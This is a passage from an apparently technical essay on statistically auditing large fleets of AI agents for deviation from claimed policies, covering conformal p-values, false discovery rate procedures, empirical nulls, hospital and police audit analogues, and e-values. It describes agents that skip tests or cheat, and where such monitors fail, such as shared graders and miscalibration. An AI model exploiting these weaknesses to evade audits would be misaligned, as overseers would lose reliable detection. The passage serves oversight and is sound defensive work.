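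Some methods can produce p-values below the lower limit, but they have drawbacks. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes a version that adds a random number to the ranking, so that p-values can come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent that outscores all of 2,000 runs then gets a p-value drawn at random between zero and 1/2,001. This p-value is still valid, but it falls within the threshold for a lone accusation only 1% of the time, and whether it does depends on the random draw rather than the agent's conduct. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that can instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores. This also gives very small p-values but, according to the paper, forfeits the guarantee on the FDR.

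### Comparing every agent with the same runs

Giving each of 10,000 agents its own 200,000 calibration runs would take two billion runs, so an auditor will want to compare all the agents with one shared set. The tests are then no longer independent, because if the calibration runs happen to have low scores, every agent looks more suspicious than it should.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR within αm₀/m when the p-values share a calibration set, because sharing creates only positive dependence. This dependence invalidates other methods, such as Fisher's combination test, a common test of the global null hypothesis that adds up the logarithms of the p-values as if they were independent. In a large fleet with three times as many agents as calibration runs, a Fisher test at a nominal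 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

The guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and audits. That may not satisfy an auditor who reuses one expensive calibration set for years, because an unlucky set produces too many false accusations in every audit. Bates and colleagues therefore devised a correction that enlarges the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration runs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. By the same formula, a lone accusation in the fleet of 10,000 would need about 920,000 calibration runs instead of 200,000.

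A comparison of ordinary and corrected conformal p-values on real data used an FDR limit of 20% and repeatedly split the data into training, calibration and test sets. For credit card fraud, ordinary p-values gave an average FDR of 19.1%, but in a tenth of the splits it was 22.8% or more. The correction lowered this 90th percentile to 20.2%, but also reduced the share of frauds detected from 68% to 61%. On a set of handwritten digits, it reduced detection much more, from 42% to 10%. The correction seems worthwhile when the auditor has a large calibration set and will reuse it many times.

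### When the calibration runs do not match the fleet

A conformal p-value can fail if honest agents work under different conditions from the calibration runs. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) tested this with three AI agents in a simulated electricity grid. One agent forecast supply and demand, another estimated voltages, and the third decided how to use batteries and when to curtail generators. At each step, a verifier scored the agents' numerical claims, turned the scores into conformal p-values and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit. The null hypothesis was that a claim was correct within a tolerance.

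The measured FDR was 10.7%, close to the limit, on steps without planted errors, but 46.8% on steps with one. The scores measured how well the claims agreed with one another and with the physics of the grid, so a wrong claim made correct ones look wrong too. At a nominal level of 5%, correct claims that shared a step with a wrong one set off false alarms 16.7% of the time. The same problem should arise in a fleet wherever honest agents work with a deviating one, because the calibration runs only show how honest agents behave among other honest agents. The procedure was still far better than no correction. On one set of simulations, testing each claim separately at the 10% level gave an FDR of 98.4%, compared with 19.0% for the full system.

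Mixing different kinds of agent in one calibration set causes a similar failure. Bahi and Masrur kept separate calibration scores for six types of claim, and the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%. When they pooled the types, the overall rate was exactly 5%, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. A fleet of purchasing agents and coding agents therefore needs a calibration set for each kind, or one kind will receive most of the false alarms.

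If the fleet differs from the calibration runs only in its mix of tasks, the auditor can weight the runs to match. For example, if difficult invoices are three times as common in the fleet's work, each calibration run on a difficult invoice counts three times. But weighting can remove the positive dependence that guarantees the procedure's FDR limit, and for some years nobody knew whether the FDR could then exceed that limit. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that it can. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration points, eight tests and a 10% limit, the FDR is 11.4%.

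That counterexample uses extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim shows that the worst relative excess of the FDR over its limit is of order √(Bm/(nα)), where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With moderate weights, the worst cases he found stayed below 0.17 times this quantity. For m = 10,000 agents, n = 200,000 runs, α = 0.05 and B = 5, that would mean an FDR of at most about 6.9%. This rule of thumb is unproved, but Lim also gives a lower testing level with a proved guarantee.

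### Agents that share a model, a prompt or a grader

Even with perfect calibration, p-values from one fleet may depend on each other. If a language model grades all the transcripts and is unusually severe one week, every agent's score drops. If many agents run on the same model, an error in the auditor's estimate of that model's normal behaviour shifts all their p-values. A shared prompt can make agents react alike to an unusual event, so they may all turn to the web browser when a database fails. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. In the electricity grid, a check that compared the forecaster with five similar models caught only 19.4% of its natural errors on load forecasts, because those models shared the errors.

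These examples tend to push p-values in the same direction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under positive regression dependence on the honest agents. Loosely, this means that a low p-value for an honest agent never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. Formally, for every honest agent and every increasing set of possible audit results, the probability that the result lies in the set, given that the agent's p-value is at most x, does not fall as x rises. A set is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a result never takes that result out of the set. For example, the results in which at least half the p-values exceed 0.1 form an increasing set.

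Wang shows why this is enough. Let b(r) be the probability of at least r accusations, given that a particular honest agent's p-value is at most rα/m. The agent's expected addition to the false discovery proportion is at most α/m times the sum, over r, of the probability of exactly r accusations under the same condition. Each of these probabilities equals b(r) minus the probability of at least r + 1 accusations, still under that condition. Positive dependence implies that loosening the condition to a p-value of at most (r + 1)α/m cannot raise the probability of at least r + 1 accusations, so each term is at most b(r) − b(r + 1). These differences add up to b(1), which is at most 1. The agent therefore adds at most α/m, the same bound as with independent tests.

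The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) relies on this result for p-values with a shared calibration set. For other kinds of dependence, an auditor can rarely verify the condition. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, note that it fails for negatively correlated test statistics. These could arise if agents compete for the same tasks, so that when one agent uses a tool heavily, the others use it less. The condition also fails for correlated two-sided tests, which would flag an agent for using the browser either too much or too little. They cite earlier simulations in which the FDR stayed within its limit under more general conditions, which is reassuring but not a proof.

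### A correction for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure controls the FDR under every form of dependence if the auditor first divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The divisor is about 2.9 for ten tests and 9.8 for 10,000.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m comes from the worst possible dependence between an honest agent's p-value and the number of agents accused. The range from zero to α can be divided into m slices of width α/m. If an honest agent's p-value lies in slice r, the auditor accuses that agent only if there are at least r accusations in total, so the agent adds at most 1/r to the false discovery proportion. In the worst case, there are exactly r accusations whenever the p-value lies in slice r, and the agent adds the full 1/r. A uniformly distributed p-value lands in each slice with probability α/m, so the agent's expected addition is at most α/m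 times the sum. This worst case cannot occur when the p-values are independent or positively dependent.

In the audit of ten agents, the correction lowers α from 0.05 to 0.017. The first three thresholds become 0.0017, 0.0034 and 0.0051. The first two p-values are below their thresholds, but the third, 0.0061, is not, and neither is any later one. The auditor accuses two agents, as with Bonferroni.

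The comparison is similar in the fleet of 10,000, where the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure catches about 11 of 100 deviating agents, no more than Bonferroni. Bonferroni also controls the FWER under any dependence, so there is little reason to prefer Benjamini–Yekutieli here. It becomes useful when deviation is common. With 1,000 deviating agents, it catches about 340 and Bonferroni about 106.

For most fleets, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable choice when the tests are one-sided and the factors the agents share move their p-values in the same direction. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, or Bonferroni, is safer when agents compete with each other or when the relationship between their scores is unknown.

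### When one audit is far from the average

Positive dependence leaves the FDR within its limit but can make results vary widely from one audit to the next. In an extreme case, all 10,000 agents are honest and one grader's severity determines every score, so every agent receives the same p-value. In 95% of audits this p-value is above 0.05, which means it exceeds every threshold and the auditor accuses nobody. In the other 5% it is at or below 0.05, the threshold for k = 10,000, and the auditor accuses the entire fleet. The FDR is 5%, but the auditor makes an average of 500 false accusations per audit. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction would make accusations of the whole fleet about ten times rarer, but each would still include all 10,000 agents.

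Kluger and Owen called this behaviour bursty and studied which kinds of correlation cause it. They simulated 22,283 tests, a tenth with real effects, and set an FDR limit of 10%. When tests had a correlation of 0.5 within blocks of 100, the false discovery proportion stayed close to its average. When three common factors, estimated from gene data, linked tests across the whole collection, the proportion was often small but occasionally far above the limit. The FDR was below 10% in both cases. Bursts were worst when real effects were rare, because there were few true findings to offset many false ones.

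A fleet of many small, separate teams therefore poses little danger, even if agents within a team are strongly correlated. A grader or model shared by the whole fleet is a much greater concern, especially if deviation is rare, as auditors usually hope. Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the common factors and removing them from the test statistics before applying the procedure. If the fleet shares a grader, the auditor could have it score fresh calibration runs alongside the agents' records, so that a week of severe grading raises both sets of scores.

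An average can also look harmless because most audits flag nothing. In the electricity grid, where each step was a separate audit, the overall FDR was 18.1%, less than twice its limit. Most steps produced no flags and counted as zero. On the steps that did produce flags, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were correct, so most of the flags an operator saw would have been false.

### Bounds on the false share of a particular audit

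An auditor who accepts some chance of error can often limit how many accusations in a particular audit are false. Suppose the auditor of the fleet of 10,000 fixes a threshold of 0.00018 in advance and the tests are independent. The expected number of false accusations is at most 1.8, and the probability of more than four is about 4%. If the audit accuses 36 agents, the auditor can report with 96% confidence that no more than four of them, or 11%, are honest. This bound is weaker than 5%, but it applies to this particular list.

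The calculation fails if the auditor chooses the threshold after seeing the p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also fails if the auditor sees few accusations at α = 0.05 and tries 0.10 instead. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, simulated an analyst who raised α in steps of 0.05 until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false selections was higher than the final α.

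Their remedy is an upper bound on the false discovery proportion that holds at every threshold simultaneously, with a confidence such as 90%. If all the agents are honest, the joint distribution of their conformal p-values depends only on the numbers of agents and calibration runs, whatever the policy or the score. The auditor can therefore simulate honest fleets by drawing random numbers and ranking them. Each simulated fleet gives a curve showing how many p-values lie at or below each threshold, and the auditor finds a boundary that 90% of these curves never exceed. In the real audit, the boundary's height at any threshold is an upper bound on the number of false accusations there. Dividing it by the number of accusations at that threshold bounds the false discovery proportion.

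Song and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. One uses an upper limit on the number of honest agents. The other uses the fact that adding ten names to a list can add at most ten false accusations, so strong evidence at a strict threshold also improves the bound at looser ones. In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, a tenth of them outliers, the 90% bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 trials. In an experiment to select promising pairs of drugs and biological targets, it held in 92 of 100.

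The auditor can then look at the whole list, decide how far down to go, and report a bound for the agents accused. Because the bound has to cover every choice, it can be loose at any one threshold, including the one the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would choose. It also depends on the same exchangeability as the p-values. If a deviating agent makes honest agents in its fleet look suspicious, as happened in the electricity grid, the simulated fleets no longer resemble the real one, and the bound may be too low.

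## Estimating the false share from the fleet's own results

An auditor who tests only one agent has to rely on theory or calibration runs to learn how honest agents score, but one who tests 10,000 can also use the results themselves. If most of the fleet is honest, the results show roughly how many agents are honest and whether honest agents score as the test assumes.

### How many agents are honest

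When the tests are exact, the p-values of honest agents spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of deviating agents cluster near zero. Large p-values therefore come almost entirely from honest agents. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, turned this into an estimate. The auditor chooses a cut-off λ, such as 0.5, and counts the p-values above it:

estimated honest share = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m)

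The denominator is the number of p-values expected to exceed λ if all m agents were honest. With λ = 0.5, if 4,000 of 10,000 p-values exceed λ, the estimated share of honest agents is 4,000/5,000, or 80%. This estimate tends to be slightly too high because a few deviating agents also have large p-values, but it errs on the side of caution. Raising λ excludes more deviating agents but leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate noisier.

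With this estimate, an auditor can work out the false share of a list without knowing who deviates. In the fleet of 10,000 with 100 deviating agents, testing at level 0.01 without correction produced 179 accusations. About 4,950 of the p-values would exceed 0.5, which implies 9,900 honest agents. The test produces false accusations against 1% of those, or 99, so about 55% of the 179 accusations are false.

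The estimate also makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure less conservative. The procedure's actual FDR is only αm₀/m, and dividing α by the estimated honest share raises it to about α. In the audit of ten agents, two p-values exceeded 0.5, so the estimated honest share is 2/5, or 40%, and the auditor runs the procedure at 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The sixth threshold rises from 0.030 to 0.075, and the sixth agent, with a p-value of 0.038, joins the five already accused. Ten p-values are far too few for a reliable estimate.

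The gain is largest when deviation is common. If half the fleet of 10,000 deviated, the ordinary procedure with a 5% limit would catch about 4,390 of the 5,000 deviating agents, and the adjusted one would catch about 4,680. False accusations would rise from about 113 to 246, or 5% of all accusations, which is the share the auditor had agreed to accept. In one of Storey's simulations, with 1,000 tests and 40% of the null hypotheses true, his method detected 37% of the real effects, compared with 20% for Benjamini–Hochberg at the same estimated FDR.

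The adjustment helps very little when deviation is rare. If 1% of the fleet deviates, it raises α from 5% to about 5.05%. The estimate also can't show whether any agents deviate, because its standard error in a fleet of 10,000 is about one percentage point, as large as the deviating share.

The adjustment is also less protective when the tests are dependent. Storey, Taylor and Siegmund proved in 2004 that a version which adds one to the count of large p-values controls the FDR when the tests are independent, but this guarantee doesn't extend to positively dependent tests. Suppose one grader's severity gives a whole fleet of honest agents the same p-value. An auditor using the adjusted procedure with λ = 0.5 then accuses them all in half of audits instead of 5%. Whenever the shared p-value falls below 0.5, the auditor sees no large p-values and concludes that hardly any agents are honest.

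*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates a share of true null hypotheses for a different purpose, which is to bound the proportion of one agent's decisions that were correct when only noisy experiments can show whether a decision helped. In the paper's case study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up a Python package. The estimated share of changes that cut the running time by at least 5% was no lower than about 15% for Opus and no higher than 11% for Haiku.

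The same mathematics can bound the honest share of a fleet if "this agent is honest" replaces "this decision was correct". The auditor needs an e-value for each agent, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the agent is honest. In the version that corresponds to λ = 0.5, an agent with e-value e counts as 2 − e, or as zero if e is above 2, and the estimate is the average of these counts. This estimate is never higher than the one from converting the e-values to p-values and using Storey's formula, which counts every agent with an e-value up to 2 as a full 2. Over many audits, it averages at least the true honest share, however the agents depend on one another. This makes it a useful check on how widespread deviation is, but doesn't make it safe to use in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when agents share a grader.

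### The probability that an accused agent is honest

An investigator who picks a name from the list will want to know how likely that particular agent is to be honest. A large fleet makes it possible to estimate this probability. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, does so by treating the results as a mixture of two groups. A share π₀ of the agents is honest, and their scores have probability density f₀. The remaining share, π₁, deviates, and its scores have density f₁. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with score z is honest is

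fdr(z) = π₀f₀(z) / (π₀f₀(z) + π₁f₁(z))

Statisticians call this the local false discovery rate. Replacing the two curves' heights at z with the areas under them beyond z gives the corresponding share among all agents scoring above z.

Suppose 99% of the agents in a fleet are honest, and their scores follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the other 1% follow N(3,1).

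| Score z | Honest among agents scoring exactly z | Honest among all agents scoring above z |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 52% | 21% |
| 3.5 | 20% | 7% |
| 4.0 | 5% | 2% |
| 5.0 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

In a fleet of 10,000, about 33 agents score above 3.5, and two or three of them, or about 7%, are honest. But an agent that scores exactly 3.5 has a 20% chance of being honest. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit would accuse every agent that scores above about 3.64, where the chance of being honest is 14%. An FDR of 5% therefore doesn't mean that each accused agent is 95% likely to have deviated.

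The auditor can estimate the share of false leads near a given score by dividing the number of honest agents expected there by the number of agents observed there. This doesn't require knowing how deviating agents score. Efron illustrates the method with a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, and chance alone would put 2.68 there, so about 16% of the seventeen were probably false leads. Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores raised the estimate to 24%.

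Efron reports only cases with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less, a cut-off he admits is subjective. In the prostate data, 51 genes met it. The estimated share of unaffected genes was 93%, which implies that about 422 genes really differed between the two groups of men, but most were mixed in with too many unaffected genes to be identified. A fleet audit could likewise leave an auditor fairly sure that hundreds of agents deviate but able to name only fifty.

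The local rate also treats all agents with the same score alike, whatever else the auditor knows about them. Suppose 90% of the fleet is honest and an agent's score gives a local rate of 40%, meaning a 40% probability that it is honest. If the agent belongs to a group in which only half are honest, perhaps agents that customers had already complained about, Efron's formula lowers that probability to 6.9%.

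### When honest agents vary more than the test assumes

All these calculations depend on knowing the distribution of honest agents' scores. If their standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, about 7.6 times as many honest agents exceed 3.5, or 17 or 18 in the fleet of 10,000 instead of two or three. If the deviating agents' scores stay the same, the false share above 3.5 rises from 7% to 36%.

Honest agents can easily vary this much. Some may receive harder tasks or more demanding users than the auditor's calculation allows for. Sessions within one agent's record may also depend on each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent sessions. Efron describes both problems in gene studies and warns that tests based on shuffling labels do not detect the first.

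A large fleet lets the auditor check how much honest agents' scores really vary. If most agents are honest, those in the middle of the distribution are nearly all honest, so the auditor fits a normal curve to the central part of the histogram and uses its mean and standard deviation in place of 0 and 1. Efron calls the fitted curve the empirical null. A rough version estimates the standard deviation as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which is correct if the scores are normal. Agents in the far tails barely affect this estimate.

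The choice of null can greatly change the number of findings. In a comparison of two inherited types of breast cancer, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit found 107 genes when Efron used the theoretical N(0,1) and none when he used the empirical null. In a study of HIV patients, the central scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75 rather than the theoretical 1, and using the empirical null raised the number of findings from 22 to 180. Even when estimating the null is the right choice, it makes the estimated false discovery rates more uncertain, by a factor of two to three in Efron's simulations.

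Measuring the spread also helps the auditor spot the bursts of false accusations that shared graders and models can cause. Efron simulated 1,000 studies with 3,000 tests each, of which 2,700 were null and correlated with one another. Each null score individually followed N(0,1), and under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit, the false share averaged 9.1%. But it averaged 3% in the 5% of simulations with the narrowest central spread, and 29% in the 5% with the widest. The auditor can measure this spread before accusing anyone, and an unusually wide one is a reason to distrust the list, even though the FDR guarantee still holds.

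### When many agents deviate together

The middle of the distribution shows how honest agents behave only if most of the agents there are honest. Suppose honest scores follow N(0,1), but a faulty update raises the scores of 30% of the fleet by 1.5 on average. The middle of the fleet then looks like a normal distribution centred at about 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.2. An auditor who took this for honest variation would find a score of 4.7 no more suspicious than a score of 3.5 under the true honest distribution. A share of 30% is plausible, since cheating reached that level in some of Vaid's networks.

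*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) shows when the method can succeed. It assumes that the tests are independent and that honest scores are normal with an unknown mean and standard deviation, while deviating scores can be anything. More than half the agents must be honest, because otherwise the data can't show which group is honest. Even then, a procedure can keep to its FDR limit and match the power Benjamini–Hochberg would have if the true null were known only if the number of deviating agents is well below n/log n, where n is the number of tests. For 10,000 agents, n/log n is about 1,100, but the result gives only an order of magnitude. Roquain and Verzelen consider routine use of an empirical null questionable once about 10% of the tests have real effects.

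This result is about the worst case. In the paper's illustration, with 1,000 tests and 150 real effects, estimating the null worked nearly as well as knowing it. But auditors can't tell from the scores alone whether their case is a bad one.

The auditor has some partial remedies. If deviation can only raise scores, the auditor can estimate the honest spread from the lower half of the distribution, where few deviating agents appear. Roquain and Verzelen also suggest finding all the null distributions that fit the data reasonably well and rerunning the procedure with each. If the list of accused agents hardly changes, the auditor can have some confidence in it. Calibration runs offer a more independent check, provided they cover the same variety of tasks and users as the fleet. If the fleet's scores vary much more than the scores from those runs, the auditor should investigate before attributing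 the extra variation to honest differences.

### Audits of hospitals

Hospital regulators met these problems long before auditors of AI agents did. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the regulator in England compared National Health Service trusts, which run its hospitals. One example covers the change in 168 trusts' rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, between two successive years. Sixteen trusts fell outside the limits that should contain 95% of ordinary trusts. We would expect 8.4 to do so by chance alone, so about half of the sixteen may have done nothing unusual.

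They applied the same arithmetic to HealthGrades, an American rating system that gave one star or five stars to hospitals outside a central 90% range. If all hospitals were alike, 5% would get one star and 5% would get five. HealthGrades reported 10% to 15% of hospitals in each category, which suggests that between a third and a half of these ratings were false.

Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter had shown in 2008 how to replace such limits with ones that control the FDR. Their null hypothesis was that every provider has the same underlying rate after adjusting for differences between patients. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, later argued for a looser null hypothesis. No adjustment for patients is perfect, so ordinary hospitals will differ somewhat for reasons outside their control. If chance gives a hospital's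 measured rate a variance of σ², and the true rates of ordinary hospitals have a variance of τ², the auditor should judge the hospital against a total variance of σ² + τ².

How much this matters depends on how well the adjustment works. For deaths after heart surgery in 37 New York hospitals in 2003, the state had a detailed model of each patient's risk, and the limits for an average hospital widened by only about 10%. For infections with *Clostridium difficile* in 163 English trusts, the adjustment was crude. The limits became more than two and a half times as wide, and nearly all the trusts that had looked unusual fell back inside them. Such wide limits protect honest trusts but could also hide bad ones, so improving the adjustment is better where possible. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend pulling in the most extreme values before estimating τ², so that extreme trusts don't inflate it.

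Their formula also corrects a weakness of using one standard deviation, such as 1.2, for a whole fleet. A longer record reduces chance variation but not the differences between honest agents' true rates. Suppose honest agents open the browser in 10% of sessions on average, and their true rates vary with their work, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Allowing for these differences widens the limits by about 3% for an agent with 50 sessions, but makes them about three and a half times as wide for one with 10,000. Without this allowance, an auditor would accuse the busiest honest agents because their records are long enough to reveal harmless differences.

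### An audit of New York police officers

*Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) audited individual police officers to find those who stopped an unusually high proportion of black and Hispanic pedestrians. It used data on 500,000 stops in New York City in 2006 and examined nearly 3,000 officers who regularly made such stops. An officer's raw proportion is weak evidence of bias, because officers work in different neighbourhoods and at different hours.

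Ridgeway and MacDonald therefore built a separate benchmark for each officer from colleagues' stops, giving more weight to stops made in similar circumstances. They then used a regression to adjust for the remaining differences. Statisticians call this combination doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the weights or the regression model is correct. They used the false discovery rate to decide whom to flag, and flagged 15 officers. Separate tests at the 1% level would have flagged about 30 even if no officer differed from the benchmark.

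The design suits a fleet of agents whose claimed policy nobody has written down, since the auditor can compare each agent with others doing similar work. But 15 flags among 3,000 officers don't show that the rest of the department was unbiased. If all officers stopped black pedestrians too often by the same amount, every benchmark would contain the same bias and nobody would stand out. Likewise, if a provider replaced the model behind every agent with a cheaper one, the auditor couldn't detect the change by comparing the agents with each other, and would need to compare them with runs of the model the provider had promised.

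## E-values and the e-BH procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee depends on how the agents' p-values are related, which an auditor can rarely verify. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under any dependence, but in a fleet of 10,000 agents it divides the testing level by almost ten. An auditor can avoid both problems by measuring the evidence against each agent with an e-value instead of a p-value. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proves that e-BH, a close variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then limits the FDR under any dependence without a correction.

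### A bet against the claimed policy

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the agent follows its claimed policy. One can read it as the payoff of a one-unit bet on the agent's behavior that makes no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. A large payoff is therefore evidence that the agent deviates from its policy. If the agent follows its policy, the payoff is 20 or more with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise the average payoff would exceed 1. The same reasoning holds for any level α, so to test a single agent at that level, the auditor accuses it if its e-value reaches 1/α.

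Suppose a coding agent's claimed policy skips the tests on 2% of the changes it submits, and the auditor suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper model that skips them on 4%. The auditor can use the likelihood ratio, the probability of the agent's action under the suspected policy divided by its probability under the claimed one. A skipped test gives 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a completed test gives 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. Under the claimed policy, the ratio averages 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1. The claimed probabilities cancel and leave the suspected ones, which add up to 1. This holds for any suspected policy, so a likelihood ratio against a fully specified claimed policy is always an e-value.

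After the first change, the auditor can stake the whole payoff on the second, and so on. The e-values multiply, and the product is an e-value because each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. The auditor may revise the suspected policy between bets, but must settle each bet's terms before seeing the action. The sessions don't have to be independent, as long as the claimed policy gives the right probability in each situation. Such products also underlie e-processes, which let an auditor choose when to stop.

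The evidence multiplies from one change to the next, so its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. If the agent really skips 4% of tests, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.0079, per change. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the evidence typically takes about 380 changes to reach 20. If the agent is honest, the logarithm falls by an average of about 0.0063 per change, and after 960 changes the evidence is typically about 0.002.

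The bet grows slowly if the auditor suspects the wrong policy. Against an agent that skips 3% of tests, the bet on 4% takes about 9,600 changes to reach 2,000. An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect can divide the first unit equally among bets on 3%, 4% and 10%. The total is then the average of three e-values, which is also an e-value because the average of their expected values is still at most 1. This average is at least a third of the largest of the three e-values, so it typically reaches 2,000 against the 3% agent within about 3,900 changes.

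The average of several e-values for the same hypothesis is a valid e-value, however they depend on each other. Multiplying them requires each new e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the earlier results. If one audit gives an agent an e-value of 3 and a second audit of fresh behaviour gives 10, the auditor can report the product, 30. If the two audits may have used some of the same records, the auditor can still report the average, 6.5, but reporting the larger value would not be valid.

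Some e-values can be calculated with very little knowledge of the claimed policy. In Wang and Ramdas's example of looking for skilful traders, the null hypothesis is that a trader makes no profit on average in any month, whatever happened earlier. The amount that $1 invested with the trader would have grown to is then an e-value, and nobody needs to know the distribution of returns or how the traders influence each other. An auditor could test a claim that an agent spends at most $50 per task on average in the same way, by dividing the amount spent on each task by $50 and multiplying the results together.

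### Converting p-values

An auditor who already has p-values can convert them to e-values, but the conversion loses evidence. Taking the reciprocal turns an e-value into a valid p-value, but it generally doesn't turn a p-value into an e-value, because the expected value of 1/p is infinite when p is uniform between 0 and 1. The auditor instead needs a calibrator, a decreasing function with an area of 1 under its curve between 0 and 1. A common choice, which Madras and colleagues used, is κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes beforehand. A smaller κ gives larger e-values for extremely small p-values and smaller e-values for moderate ones.

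Suppose an agent skips the tests on 29 of 720 changes. Under the claimed policy, the probability of 29 or more skips is 0.0004. This is the p-value, and its reciprocal is 2,500, but the likelihood ratio for the same record is only about 350. Converting the p-value to an e-value with κ = 0.5 gives 0.5/√0.0004 = 25. The best κ for this p-value, about 0.13, gives 118, but the auditor could not have known in advance to choose it. Converting the likelihood ratio of 350 to a p-value also loses evidence, because the result is 0.003 rather than 0.0004. An auditor who wants an e-value and can calculate a likelihood ratio should therefore use the likelihood ratio directly.

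### Accusing agents with e-BH

The e-BH procedure ranks the m agents from the largest e-value to the smallest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and accuses the k agents with the largest e-values. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to the reciprocals of the e-values. In a fleet of 10,000 with α = 0.05, the evidence needed against each agent depends on how many the auditor accuses together:

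| Agents accused together | e-value each one needs | Changes a typical deviating agent takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,540 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 380 |

Flagging only one agent requires an e-value 10,000 times as large as a single test at the 5% level does, but only about four times as many observations, because the e-value grows exponentially with the number of observations.

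The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. If the auditor accuses R agents, each of them has an e-value e of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/m. Each accused honest agent adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and therefore at most αe/m. An honest agent that is not accused adds nothing. The proportion is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the honest agents' e-values. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m, where m₀ is the number of honest agents.

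The proof holds however the agents' e-values depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. The same argument fails for p-values because an honest agent accused by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adds at most α/(mp) to the false discovery proportion, where p is the agent's p-value, and the expected value of 1/p can be infinite.

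Even with FDR control under any dependence, a shared grader can cause bursts of false accusations. The guarantee also requires valid e-values. Wang and Ramdas show that if honest agents' e-values average up to 1 + ε instead of 1, the FDR limit rises from α to α(1 + ε). Small errors compound when an auditor multiplies many bets. Suppose the auditor estimates the claimed rate of skipped tests as 2% when it is really 2.1%. Each bet then returns an average of 1.001 units instead of 1. After 960 changes, the expected e-value is about 2.7, so the FDR limit is about 13% instead of 5%.

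### Choosing the list or the limit afterwards

The proof requires only that every accused agent have an e-value of at least m/(αR). Statisticians call a list that meets this condition self-consistent, and *Optimal Certified Multiple Testing with E-values* (2026) notes that e-BH returns the largest such list. The auditor may choose a smaller self-consistent list for any reason, even after seeing the results. Suppose e-BH accuses 100 agents, but the auditor can investigate only the 50 that handle money. The shorter list keeps the 5% limit if each of those 50 has an e-value of at least 4,000. With p-values, choosing freely among lists that meet the corresponding condition can raise the FDR from 5% to as much as 20%, according to a result that Wang and Ramdas cite.

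An auditor can also choose α after seeing the e-values, though the guarantee changes slightly. The ratio of the false discovery proportion to the chosen α averages at most 1, even if the auditor tries 5%, finds too few agents and moves to 10%. This holds because, for every α at once, the ratio is at most the sum of the honest agents' e-values divided by m. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not have this guarantee when α is chosen after seeing the p-values.

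### Power compared with Benjamini–Hochberg

E-BH usually catches fewer deviating agents than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does when both are valid. Suppose each agent in the fleet of 10,000 has submitted 960 changes, and 100 deviating agents skip 4% of tests instead of 2%. With exact p-values, likelihood ratios as e-values and a 5% limit, independent agents would give roughly these results:

| Procedure | Valid under | Deviating agents accused | Honest agents accused |
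|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any dependence | 30 | 0 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any dependence | 42 | 0 |
| e-BH | Any dependence | 42 | 0 |
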